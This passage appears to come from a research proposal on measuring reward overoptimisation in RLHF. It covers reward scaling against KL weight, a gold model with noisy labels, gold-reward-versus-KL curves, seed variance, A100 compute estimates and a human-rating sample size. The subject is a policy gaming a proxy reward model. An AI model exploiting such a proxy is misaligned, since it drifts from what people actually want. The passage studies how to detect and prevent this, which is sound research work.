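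Halving every reward score has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the KL weight, so a reward model that compresses its scores effectively strengthens the KL penalty, even if the KL weight is unchanged. Tamber and colleagues handled this by standardising each reward model's scores on the starting policy's responses.

The gold model should come from a different family than the proxies, and it should label some pairs against its own ranking, as people do. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy setting, about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. Researchers can also use the gold model to check how often a baseline response is better than the policy's sample. If that share falls towards half during training, the game's labels are becoming little better than chance.

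Researchers should plot gold reward against KL divergence for each version, using the same training algorithm throughout. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing divergence across algorithms, because some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting the gold or proxy reward. Runs should continue to at least twice the distance at which the ordinary policy's gold reward peaks. Otherwise the test cannot show whether the game prevents a decline.

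Testing on many prompts does not measure how much results vary between training runs. PET's two runs on film reviews scored about 4.4 points apart. With that much spread, comparing three runs of PET with a perfectly stable competitor would reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Three seeds are a reasonable start, but close results need more. At 1,056 A100 hours per version, the whole test would take an estimated 16,000 A100 hours.

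Human raters should then compare the best policies from the third and fourth versions, with checkpoints chosen on separate prompts. A simulation alone cannot establish that people prefer the full game's policy, even if the simulated curves are clearly separated. About 780 prompts would be enough to detect a 55% win rate for the full game.
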